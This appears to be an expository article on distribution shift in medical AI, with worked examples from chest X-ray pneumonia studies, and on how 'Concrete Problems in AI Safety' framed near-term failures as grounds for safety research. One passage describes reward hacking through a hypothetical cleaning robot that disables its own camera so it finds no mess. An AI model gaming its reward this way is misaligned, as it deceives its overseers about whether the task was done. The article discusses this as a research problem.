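# Failed medical and field AI systems as an argument for distribution-shift research, and what that argument did for AI alignment

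## What distribution shift is and why failures in use became an argument

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning model and the data it processes in use. Medical writers usually call it dataset shift. In many of the familiar cases, a medical model scores well in the laboratory that built it but is less accurate after a hospital adopts it. From about 2016, a number of machine learning researchers cited such failures when they called for more work on the problem. Some of them also worried about far more capable future AI, but they mostly did not emphasize it.

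### Training data and deployment data

A supervised learning system is trained on examples, each pairing an input x (a scan, say) with a correct answer y (tumour or no tumour). It searches for a function that predicts y from x with as little average error on those examples as possible. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) explain in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that this approach assumes the patients a clinic later uses the function on come from the same population as the examples.

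Distribution shift means that the distribution that produced the training data, p₀, differs from the distribution in deployment, p*. The notation comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning. A model may still perform well despite the difference. But Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) observe in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that if the two distributions can differ in any way, training is arguably pointless, because performance in deployment could be arbitrarily bad. Researchers therefore classify shifts by what stays the same between the two distributions.

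In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so that p₀(x) ≠ p*(x), while p(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a dataset for estimating tumour volume from CT scans, from which the researchers have discarded the noisy images. The clinic will have noisy images, so its mix of scans will differ from the training data, although the likely tumour volume for any particular scan is unchanged. A flexible model that has learned the relation correctly can still predict well, but an overly simple one that fits only the region where training data were dense tends to be inaccurate outside it.

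The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies the influence of each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), so that cases rare in the research data but common in the clinic count for more. It can't make up for groups missing from the data entirely, such as women in a dataset that contains only men. It also doesn't always help. When Dockès and colleagues predicted smoking status for UK Biobank participants, using training and test sets with different age mixes, reweighting improved a simple linear model but made a more flexible one worse.

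Researchers classify a change of scanner differently. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, count it as covariate shift, and so does *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). Castro and colleagues treat it separately as "acquisition shift", since the patient's anatomy is the same and only the image of it has changed. Their distinction is reasonable, because covariate shift assumes that p(y|x) stays fixed, and p(y|x) changes if a new scanner makes healthy tissue look the way diseased tissue looked on the old one.

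### Prevalence shift, worked through

In prevalence shift, the share of patients with the condition changes but p(x|y) stays the same, so the illness looks as it did before. The usual example is moving a model from a specialist hospital to a general clinic. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of patients who have the condition) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of those who do not), and that 30% of patients at the hospital have the condition, compared with 3% at the clinic.

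| Per 1,000 patients | Specialist hospital | General clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 300 | 30 |
| Correct alarms | 270 | 27 |
| False alarms | 70 | 97 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 79% | 22% |

The positive predictive value, in the last row, falls from about 79% at the hospital to about 22% at the clinic, although the model is unchanged. A doctor who learned to trust its alarms at the hospital and kept doing so at the clinic would be wrong nearly four times in five.

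The most common summary score, AUC, would not show any of this. It is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Each comparison takes one patient from each group, so the sizes of the groups don't affect the score, and under pure prevalence shift the AUC is the same at both sites.

The model's output is easy to correct when the new prevalence is known. By Bayes' rule, the corrected odds are the model's odds multiplied by the ratio of the new odds of disease to the old. Odds of 3.86 (a probability of 79%) times 0.072 give odds of 0.28, or 22%. Dockès and colleagues note that this requires no new model. The correction gives the doctor a probability that reflects the new prevalence, but it does not make the alarm any better at telling the sick from the well.

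### Subpopulation shift, and telling the types apart

In subpopulation shift, the same groups of people appear in training and in use, but in different proportions. Dockès and colleagues cite work on chest X-rays in which computer-aided diagnosis proved unreliable for patients of one sex when the training cohort over-represented the other. Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose, for example, that a model is right for 95% of men and 75% of women, and men make up 90% of the data. Its overall accuracy is 93%. In a clinic where half the patients are women, its overall accuracy drops to 85%, even though its accuracy for each sex is unchanged.

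In practice, different kinds of shift occur together, and nothing identifies which ones are present. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) describes settings where nobody can know in advance whether covariate shift, prevalence shift or something in between has occurred, and the estimates differ conspicuously depending on which is assumed. If the real cause is a new scanner, correcting for prevalence can badly damage a model's calibration (the match between its stated probabilities and actual frequencies).

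Roschewitz and colleagues tested how well automatic monitors detect changes in data, using artificial shifts they made by resampling public collections of medical images. Monitors that tracked the model's outputs detected changes in prevalence well. But they detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of male to female patients on chest X-rays, and 25% of scanner changes on mammograms when given 250 examinations. Monitors that used a trained neural network to compare the images themselves detected at least 80% of those scanner changes. A hospital that monitors only its model's outputs could therefore miss many changes in its data.

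### What a held-out test set measures

Developers usually test a model by splitting the available data at random, training on one part and measuring error on the other. This guards against overfitting, where a model fits its training examples closely and fails on new ones, but it cannot reveal distribution shift. Both parts are samples from p₀, so the test score estimates the error under p₀ and does not depend on p*. More data from the same source only makes that estimate more precise.

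A data science competition in 2017 asked entrants to predict lung cancer from CT scans. Dockès and colleagues ask whether the winning model would be ready for hospitals if it was accurate on held-out examples, and answer "Most likely not." The volunteers who were scanned had to be smokers without recent pneumonia or similar problems. The model might misclassify another disease that looks like cancer on a scan, and a held-out set drawn from the same volunteers would contain few patients with such a disease.

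Testing on a random split of the data also fails to reveal shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data for reasons that need not hold elsewhere. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) mentions a hip-fracture model that relied on particular scanner models and technicians. If one scanner happens to be used for the patients most likely to have a fracture, its traces predict fractures in both the training and test sets, so a model that uses them scores higher on the test.

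The problem may not be noticeable after deployment either. Castro and colleagues point out that clinical data come without correct answers, which makes performance in use hard or impossible to measure.

External validation, which means testing a model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data, partly fills the gap. A large drop in performance there is good evidence that the model depended on something specific to the institutions it was trained on. Machine learning researchers call the corresponding goal domain generalisation, which means performing well on sources, such as hospitals or cameras, that were absent from training. For datasets that span several hospitals, Dockès and colleagues recommend holding out entire sites and checking performance on the worst site as well as the average.

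They also warn that an independent dataset is "no silver bullet". The second hospital has its own distribution, which is still not p*, and its data may have the same gaps as the first hospital's. If severely ill patients are hard to recruit everywhere, every dataset will lack them. Finlayson and colleagues suggest first running a model at the new site with its output hidden from clinicians. This comes closest to measuring p*, as long as p* doesn't change.

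A failed external test does not show why the model failed, because prevalence, scanners and the way doctors assign diagnoses may all have changed together. Some failures in use also involve no shift in the data. Finlayson and colleagues include the example of radiologists who relied too heavily on mammography software and became worse at finding disease themselves. A model more robust to new data would not obviously have prevented that harm, so a hospital failure is not necessarily a reason to fund distribution-shift research.

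### Reliability research and alignment

Research on these problems began well before 2016. In 1978 the physicians Ransohoff and Feinstein described how the range of patients in a study distorts the apparent value of a diagnostic test. In 2000 the statistician Shimodaira worked out how to reweight data under covariate shift. By 2009 there was enough research to fill a book, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela and three others. After 2016, different people were asking for this work, and for different reasons.

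From here on, reliability research means work on making machine learning systems perform dependably in use, whatever the researcher thinks about the distant future. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including systems far more capable than today's. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) call a system aligned if it acts in line with the values of some chosen party, which could be one person, an organisation or all of humanity. Earlier literature often considered only very advanced systems. For example, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is about aligning smarter-than-human AI with its operators' goals. Much of this work responds to long-term AI risk, the possibility that very capable future AI causes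 a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.

Robustness research and alignment research overlap, but they are not the same. A model that reads medical scans is unreliable if it fails on images from a new machine, and we can explain that failure without supposing that the model has goals. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists robustness and alignment as separate problems within one research agenda.

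Around 2015, it was hard to make the case for long-term AI risk to most machine learning researchers. The best-known argument was in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which is about machines much smarter than people in practically every field. Burden and colleagues describe earlier work as largely theoretical. Machine learning researchers typically propose a method, run it on a dataset and compare scores, but they couldn't do this for long-term risk because there was no system to run and no dataset.

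Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, told an interviewer that he found Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but that they came from outside the field and that it was important, for now, to stick to scenarios based on existing systems (Conn 2016, in *Transcript*). Others were less polite. Andrew Ng, of the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about the long term to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford of Microsoft called superintelligence a distraction from the real problems of existing AI, and Baum (2016) quotes her remark in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as typical of a wider reaction.

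Ariel Conn, of the Future of Life Institute, watched all four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016. She reported that speaker after speaker insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then described research that kept raising questions of control, transparency and bias. Conn and Baum both worked for organisations concerned with catastrophic risk, so their accounts show the field as frustrated advocates saw it. But Olah expressed a similar view when announcing the 2016 agenda for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, calling most earlier discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative".

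Sceptics could check failures in use for themselves, which they could not do with the long-term case. When a model breaks down in a second hospital, a sceptic can measure its performance there and try to improve on it. These cases led to the argument that methods for handling changes in data deserve more work, because deployed systems fail when their data change and the usual test does not catch it. This near-term framing justifies safety or robustness research by present failures, without appealing to long-term risk.

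For someone mainly concerned with the long term, the argument also requires that the methods carry over to far more capable systems, or that researchers who start in medical imaging later work on those systems. The near-term framing leaves this premise unstated, which is much of its appeal, and a reader can accept all the stated premises and spend a career on medical imaging. So it remains open whether arguing from present failures brought reliability research and alignment together or gave each a reason to continue without the other.

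Evidence of a link between reliability research and alignment could come from shared methods, people, funding and venues. An alignment result that depends on a technique or benchmark from reliability research would be strong evidence, while a citation in an introduction counts for little. Researchers who moved from one field to the other, or who publish in both, would also be evidence. Funding is easier to trace but harder to interpret, because a funder worried about extinction can pay for work on medical images without the grantee changing anything about it. Shared venues matter because the same reviewers then judge both kinds of paper, though two groups can attend one conference for years without going to each other's sessions.

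Even clear evidence that people and money moved between distribution-shift research and AI alignment would not show why they moved. Burden and colleagues credit the deep learning boom with drawing talent and funding into AI safety, and some of both would presumably have come without the argument from failed medical systems.

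## Concrete Problems in AI Safety, 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared in June 2016, set the pattern for the near-term framing. It reviews the literature and proposes research on five ways a machine learning system could cause an accident. Amodei and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it (a negative side effect), or disable its own camera so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It can't ask its owner about every object it might throw away, so it has to guess (scalable oversight). It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration). If it learned its job on factory floors, it might use chemicals too harsh for an office (distribution shift).

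"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case where a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. The definition applies regardless of how capable the system is or how much harm it does. It could cover a dictation system that transcribes a doctor's dose incorrectly, as well as the catastrophe Bostrom feared, in which a superintelligent machine pursues a badly specified goal. It excludes deliberate attacks and misuse, which the paper treats as separate topics.

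Much of the public discussion of AI accidents had been about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They thought that doing so could lead to needless, imprecise speculation, as some critics had complained, and that it was usually more productive to discuss practical problems with current techniques.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does briefly discuss long-term risk. Near the end, it mentions a "futurist community" that includes MIRI, and says that its own empirical approach will probably be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. It also considers it prudent to prepare for larger accidents, although the risk is harder to gauge. But its case for the research doesn't depend on these points. It argues that small accidents are reason enough, both because they do harm and because they could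 make the public lose trust in automated systems.

### Earlier statements, and what the authors believed

Others had recently put present problems first, including Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015). Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Horvitz, of Microsoft Research, was a former president. They wanted computer scientists to keep studying how people might lose control of intelligent machines, even if researchers judge the risk very small and far off, and to adopt safety practices if it turns out to be significant. But they thought work on five nearer risks was more important: bugs, cyberattacks, systems that take instructions too literally, handovers of control between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and incomes.

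Dietterich and Horvitz discuss distribution shift under the heading of bugs, without using the term. They ask how a system can behave well in situations nobody foresaw, and suggest a second process that monitors the system and intervenes or raises an alarm if its behaviour departs from the designer's intentions. They also urge companies and government agencies to fund more research on software quality, security and collaboration between people and computers.

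Jacob Steinhardt, then a PhD student, discussed catastrophe more openly in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015). He asks whether AI deserves as much engineering care as a bridge, and whether it deserves more. He argues that machine learning falls short of ordinary engineering standards, partly because it is fragile. A program that picked out names in text was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% accurate on another that looked much the same. He tentatively concludes that AI deserves more care than a bridge, because very capable AI could harm a large part of the world's population, for example by gaining a great deal of power while pursuing too narrow a goal.

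Steinhardt also distinguishes between errors in a system's factual beliefs and errors in its values. If a system has learned a false fact, failed predictions may give it evidence of the mistake, but it might never get such evidence if it has learned the wrong values. Robustness to new data mostly addresses factual errors, so it isn't obvious that progress on it would help with wrong values.

A year later Steinhardt and five co-authors wrote *Concrete Problems*, which puts both kinds of error in a single list and drops his division between ordinary and extraordinary precautions. Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano was at Berkeley and John Schulman was at OpenAI. The paper credits informal writing by Steinhardt and Christiano as an inspiration. Christiano's 2015 posts on his blog, *AI Control*, include one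 on keeping an AI safe while it improves itself. The Future of Life Institute gave him a grant. Both Steinhardt's essay and the 2016 paper thank Holden Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that funds work on risks from advanced AI.

Amodei explained his position to Seth Baum in the August 2016 interview that Conn introduced. He didn't rule out eventually facing extreme scenarios, and he called his disagreement with people who worked on them "more tactical". He wanted problems he could test, so that each experiment could correct the last. He also said that if the problems in the paper arose in a system more powerful than humans, they would lead to some of the scenarios Bostrom describes. For him, the near-term framing was a choice about how to make progress on long-term risk. So at least three of the six authors took that risk seriously and had said so in public,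 but a machine learning researcher who read only the paper would have seen little sign of it.

### The section on distributional change

Amodei and colleagues set two aims for a model trained on one distribution, p₀, and deployed on another, p*. It should often perform well on p*, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. These aims are difficult to meet because developers usually have plenty of labelled examples from p₀ but few or none from p*.

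Importance weighting, which weights each example by p*(x)/p₀(x), can help with both aims. Suppose that 10% of the recordings used to develop a speech recogniser are noisy, but half of the recordings it meets in use will be. Each noisy recording gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each quiet one gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the system gets 5% of quiet recordings and 40% of noisy ones wrong, then on 1,000 held-out recordings from the original source it makes 45 errors on quiet speech and 40 on noisy speech, an error rate of 8.5%. After weighting, the 45 errors count as 25 and the 40 count as 200, which gives an expected error rate in use of 22.5%. The developer can calculate this without transcribing any recordings from use.

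Now suppose that only one development recording in 1,000 is noisy, so its weight is 500. If the system transcribes it correctly, the estimated error rate is about 2.5%, and if not, it is about 52.5%. The true rate is still 22.5%. A common rule of thumb for how much information is left is to divide the number of examples by the average squared weight.

| Share of noisy recordings in development data | 10% | 0.1% |
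|---|---|---|
| Weight of a noisy recording | 5 | 500 |
| Average squared weight | 2.8 | 250 |
| What 1,000 recordings are worth | about 360 | about 4 |

For this reason, Amodei and colleagues warn that the variance of the estimate is very large unless p₀ and p* are close together. The variance can even be infinite. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with the same centre in both settings, and their variance in use is at least twice their variance in training, the average squared weight is infinite. Collecting more data then improves the estimate only slowly, because a rare example with an enormous weight can always distort it. The method is therefore least reliable when the shift is large, which is when a developer most needs it.

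Importance weighting also relies on the covariate-shift assumption, that p(y|x) is the same in training and in use. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this assumption "very strong" and untestable. For example, two hospitals could send a model exactly the same mix of scans, but 30% of patients with a certain shadow might have cancer at one and 10% at the other, because a harmless infection that causes the same shadow is common at the second. Nobody could detect this difference from the scans without finding out which patients had cancer, and those labels are missing. Amodei and colleagues consider this a safety problem in particular because a model that relies on a false assumption can fail silently.

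Prevalence shift, where the illness looks the same but its frequency changes, is easier to check. If only the frequency has changed, the scans at the new hospital must be a mixture of the healthy and diseased scans from training. If no mixture fits, something else has changed. But such methods require a model of what the scans look like and can perform very poorly when that model is wrong.

Another approach estimates how often the answers are wrong without trying to correct them. Suppose three classifiers each answer yes or no and make their mistakes independently. If they are all 90% accurate, any two of them agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If agreement falls to 58% at a new hospital and they are still equally accurate, their accuracy has fallen to 70%. This calculation doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* favored this approach because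 it might still work when the new data look completely different from the old, since the system then only has to report a high risk of error. But the mistakes may not be independent. If a new scanner misleads all three classifiers in the same way, they will agree with each other and be wrong.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offered less on what a system should do once it detects unfamiliar input. The system could ask a person, but there may be no time, and when the output is complicated it may not be clear what to ask. It could fall back on a cautious policy known to be safe, although the authors knew of no work that combined such policies with the detection of unfamiliar data. A robot has more options. It could move closer to a speaker it can't hear, or try something out where mistakes would do little harm. The paper described responding to unfamiliar input as an exciting and mostly unexplored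 problem.

Much of the section reviews existing work from statistics and econometrics, and researchers with no interest in superintelligence could have started on any of it immediately. One proposed experiment was to train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and make its stated confidence match its accuracy on noisy and accented speech.

### A hypothetical diagnosis and a real speech recogniser

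"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives its medical example in one sentence, saying that a classifier could make a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the case for a human to check. The example is hypothetical and names no hospital, product or patient, because documented hospital failures came later. Dietterich used a similar example in the video he and Horvitz recorded for their article, saying that a system making medical recommendations must be prepared for a patient with a new disease.

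Some of the paper's authors had seen for themselves that speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings performed very poorly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. Amodei, who had worked on speech at Baidu, told Baum that a recogniser trained on unaccented American speakers with no background noise did very well until he tested it on accents or noise. This is good evidence that distribution shift causes confident errors, but it came from a laboratory and could not show how much harm such errors do in a clinic, where a doctor may or may not notice them.

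In the interview, Amodei also cited a publicly known failure in which Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. He attributed this partly to training photographs that were mostly of white people. He said a better system would have detected that the input was unfamiliar and applied labels more cautiously. He gave no figures and also blamed a problem with the classifier itself, so the case is weaker evidence than the speech results.

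Amodei said the paper's reception was more positive than he had expected. Journalists presented it as Google taking a practical approach to AI safety. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term concerns, had told a reporter that "these are the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought people like Etzioni had been bothered by vagueness about how anyone would work on the problem, and the paper gave them something they could write papers about. He said people worried about long-term risk liked it too. Baum was delighted to find a message that appealed to both groups.

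All of this comes from Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, in a conversation two months after it appeared with Baum, who wanted the approach to succeed. It shows that critics of long-term concerns could approve of the agenda, but not that either group had started to use the other's work. When Baum worried that researchers might ignore safety, Amodei replied that he didn't mind if much of the field left it to others, as long as enough people worked on it.

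The two groups could also approve of the paper while disagreeing about what a solution would have to achieve. The Future of Life Institute's podcast page, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016), describes long-term concerns as mostly similar to short-term ones, except that the damage could be greater. In MIRI's machine learning agenda, Taylor and colleagues (2016) set a stricter standard. They say that solutions must also apply to systems much more capable than those of 2016, and they reject any that depend on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. A better-calibrated speech recogniser would be a success by the standards of *Concrete Problems*, but not by MIRI's.

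### Raji and Dobbe's criticism

The most direct criticism of the agenda is that it neglects how deployed systems fail. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper from the AI Now Institute, compares each of three of the five problems with real cases.

The examples chosen for safe exploration were two fatal car crashes. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards, but US investigators found that they rarely did, and blamed an inadequate safety culture. In Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck. Press reports said that the software had failed to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have taken over but didn't,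 and investigators listed overreliance on automation among the main causes.

Raji and Dobbe point out that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, where failures were to be expected. Safety depended on the safeguards working when the software failed, but people didn't use them properly. Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators rarely attribute such accidents to a technical malfunction alone, and they call for safety research that starts from case studies, covers everyday engineering work such as testing and maintenance, and involves the people a system affects.

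The crashes support them well and are also examples of the handover problem, which Dietterich and Horvitz had raised in 2015 using airline pilots and autopilots. None of the five problems in the 2016 agenda is primarily about handovers.

The medical case is less convincing. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a tool, based on IBM's Watson, that gave advice on cancer treatment. According to Raji and Dobbe, the tool learned from guidelines and journal articles because privacy law kept it from patient records, and its advice was often too general to be useful. They add that it could not adapt when a new drug changed lung cancer treatment in 2018, and that the programme shut down "as a result". But the article they cite for the shutdown is from 2017, so the new drug can't have contributed to it. And the internal investigation they cite for the tool's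 medical shortcomings was, judging by its title, a review of procurement procedures.

Raji and Dobbe present Watson as a failure of scalable oversight. As they describe it, though, the failure looks more like distribution shift, because the system learned from published studies and was then used to advise on real patients. Distribution shift is one of the two problems they did not examine.

The best reply to them starts with that omission. The crashes also began with a perception system that failed on an unusual scene, and a system that met the agenda's second aim might have warned the driver in time. Human oversight often depends on such warnings. If a model is confidently wrong and gives no warning, even a conscientious doctor may have no reason to look again. Amodei and colleagues also never claimed that their five problems covered everything that goes wrong with AI, and they said they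 strongly supported work on privacy, fairness and policy. Raji and Dobbe accept that the existing vocabulary covers a range of real failures.

Later work by people concerned with long-term risk moved some way towards the critics' position. Hendrycks and colleagues, who again included Schulman and Steinhardt, added reducing deployment hazards to their 2021 agenda. Mazeika (2022), in a guide to existential risk written with Hendrycks, borrowed from hazard analysis and systems safety, which are established methods for making large systems safer. The dispute continued, and Dobbe made a similar complaint about the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

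The reply shows that research on distribution shift is worth doing, but not how many accidents it would prevent. The woman in Tempe might have lived, even with the same software, if Uber's managers had checked on their operators. This matters more for the near-term framing than for an argument from long-term risk, because someone who justifies research by pointing to present failures is making a claim about what caused them, which a critic can check against the accident report.

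## Chest X-ray models for pneumonia and COVID-19

Amodei and colleagues (2016) used a hypothetical example when they wrote about confident misdiagnosis. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used real chest X-rays to test whether a neural network that finds pneumonia in one hospital's images can also find it in another's. As far as they knew, nobody had checked this for any deep learning model in radiology.

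### Three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They rebuilt CheXNet, a pneumonia model whose developers had reported its performance on NIH images, and trained one version on NIH patients, one on Mount Sinai patients and one on both. They held out a fifth of the patients at each of these two hospitals for internal testing and used the Indiana images only for external testing. The study was a simulation on old images, so it did not affect any patient's treatment.

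| AUC of the version trained on | NIH patients | Mount Sinai patients | Both, mixed together | Indiana patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Every version had a lower AUC at outside hospitals than on new patients from its own source, although the drop was statistically significant in only three of the five comparisons. The other two were both at Indiana, where only 39 of the 3,807 images showed pneumonia, which makes a modest decline hard to detect.

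The version trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of their patients, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The AUC can be higher on the mixture than on either part because it then includes comparisons between patients at different hospitals.

### Scoring well by recognising the hospital

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 patients, and 30% of patients at hospital A and 2% at hospital B have pneumonia. A predictor ignores the lungs and gives everyone at A a higher score than everyone at B. To find its AUC, we compare each patient who has pneumonia with each patient who doesn't.

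| Patient with pneumonia | Patient without | Number of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | From B | 300 × 980 = 294,000 | Correct |
| From A | From A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | Tie |
| From B | From B | 20 × 980 = 19,600 | Tie |
| From B | From A | 20 × 700 = 14,000 | Wrong |

A tie counts as half, so the predictor gets credit for 408,800 of 537,600 pairs, an AUC of about 0.76. That is slightly better than the NIH version of the real model did on its own patients. But the AUC is 0.5 within hospital A or hospital B, and it would also be 0.5 at a third hospital, where everyone gets the same score. Although prevalence doesn't affect the AUC at a single hospital, differences in prevalence between hospitals can greatly change the AUC when developers pool their data.

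The real gap in prevalence was even wider, at 34.2% for Mount Sinai and 1.2% for NIH. After outside reviewers commented on the study, Zech and colleagues calculated that a predictor using only the patient's hospital would score 0.861 on their mixed test set. If pneumonia was as common in the test images as in the full data, about 73% of the comparisons paired a Mount Sinai patient who had pneumonia with an NIH patient who didn't. This also explains why the model trained only on Mount Sinai images did better on the mixed test set than on images from either hospital alone.

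A model can use this shortcut only if it can identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do so, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Removing the tokens wouldn't have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

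The same thing happened inside Mount Sinai. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no mistakes on 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department). A hospital that trains a model on its own patients for its own use could therefore have the same problem on a smaller scale.

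This evidence shows that the pneumonia model could have used the hospital's identity, but not that it did. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Overall pneumonia prevalence was 5% in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC on the two hospitals mixed | AUC at Indiana |
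|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The best evidence in the study is that the model did better on the internal test the more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, and that the internal and external scores were almost the same when the hospital predicted nothing. Whether the shortcut made the model worse at Indiana is less certain. The confidence intervals there overlap, running from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced training set and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the most unequal one. The study tested whether each model's score dropped between the internal and external tests, but not whether one model did worse at Indiana than another.

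In the original data, the version trained on both hospitals had the largest drop in AUC, from 0.931 to 0.815, but it also had the highest AUC of the three at Indiana. A hospital there would have been right to choose it, as long as it didn't expect an AUC of 0.931. The model would still have been a poor screening tool, because at a setting that caught nearly all the pneumonia cases, about 99 in 100 of the X-rays it flagged were false positives.

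Zech and colleagues could not say how much each difference between the hospitals contributed. Most Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as pneumonia whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A looser label changes p(y|x), so the resulting shift is neither covariate shift nor prevalence shift.

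Later methods do not fully solve this. Roschewitz and colleagues identify the type of shift by estimating the disease prevalence in the new data, resampling the old images to match it, and comparing the two sets again. If they still differ, the images themselves must have changed. The method is practical because it needs no diagnoses from the new hospital. Without them, though, it can't detect that the new hospital's radiologists use the word "pneumonia" more freely.

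The study's July 2018 preprint was titled *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. The journal version's title, which uses the phrase "variable generalization performance", makes a more modest claim and summarizes the results better.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Zech and colleagues also mentioned a shortcut that testing at another hospital might not reveal. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, and many X-rays in the NIH collection show patients who already have one. A model could learn to find the drain, which is easier to see than the collapsed lung. It would then do well at any hospital that uses drains, but might miss an untreated patient in the emergency department.

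*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) measured how well a model detected collapsed lungs in patients with and without chest drains, which are used to treat the condition. The model was a copy of CheXNet that Zech had made public. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without drains. He then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall AUC of 0.87 mostly reflected patients who had already been treated. A collapsed lung can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

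The three figures are slightly inconsistent. If all three used the same comparison group of patients without a collapsed lung, the overall AUC should be the average of the other two, weighted 80 to 20, or about 0.91. Perhaps the radiologist's labels excluded some images that the original labels had counted as collapsed lungs. But the gap in AUC between treated and untreated patients is much larger than this discrepancy.

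Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, in which a single label covers several kinds of case that nobody has recorded separately, and the model does badly on one of them. This can happen even when the model hasn't learned a shortcut. A hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the femur. Both groups were small, with 38 and 81 cases. Another model, for X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, where the original labels were often wrong. The researchers thought the lower score for joint disease was unlikely to matter to patients.

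Hidden stratification differs from a change of hospital because the model can fail without any change in the data. The training and test images came from the same source, p₀, and another random sample from that source would give the same high overall score. The model was already bad at untreated cases when its developers finished it. Distribution shift occurs when someone uses the model on a different mix of patients. If only 10% of the collapsed lungs in an emergency department already had drains, and the two group AUCs stayed the same, the weighted average would fall from 0.91 to about 0.79. This is subpopulation shift, and a developer could predict the drop from the original test set if the images were labeled for drains.

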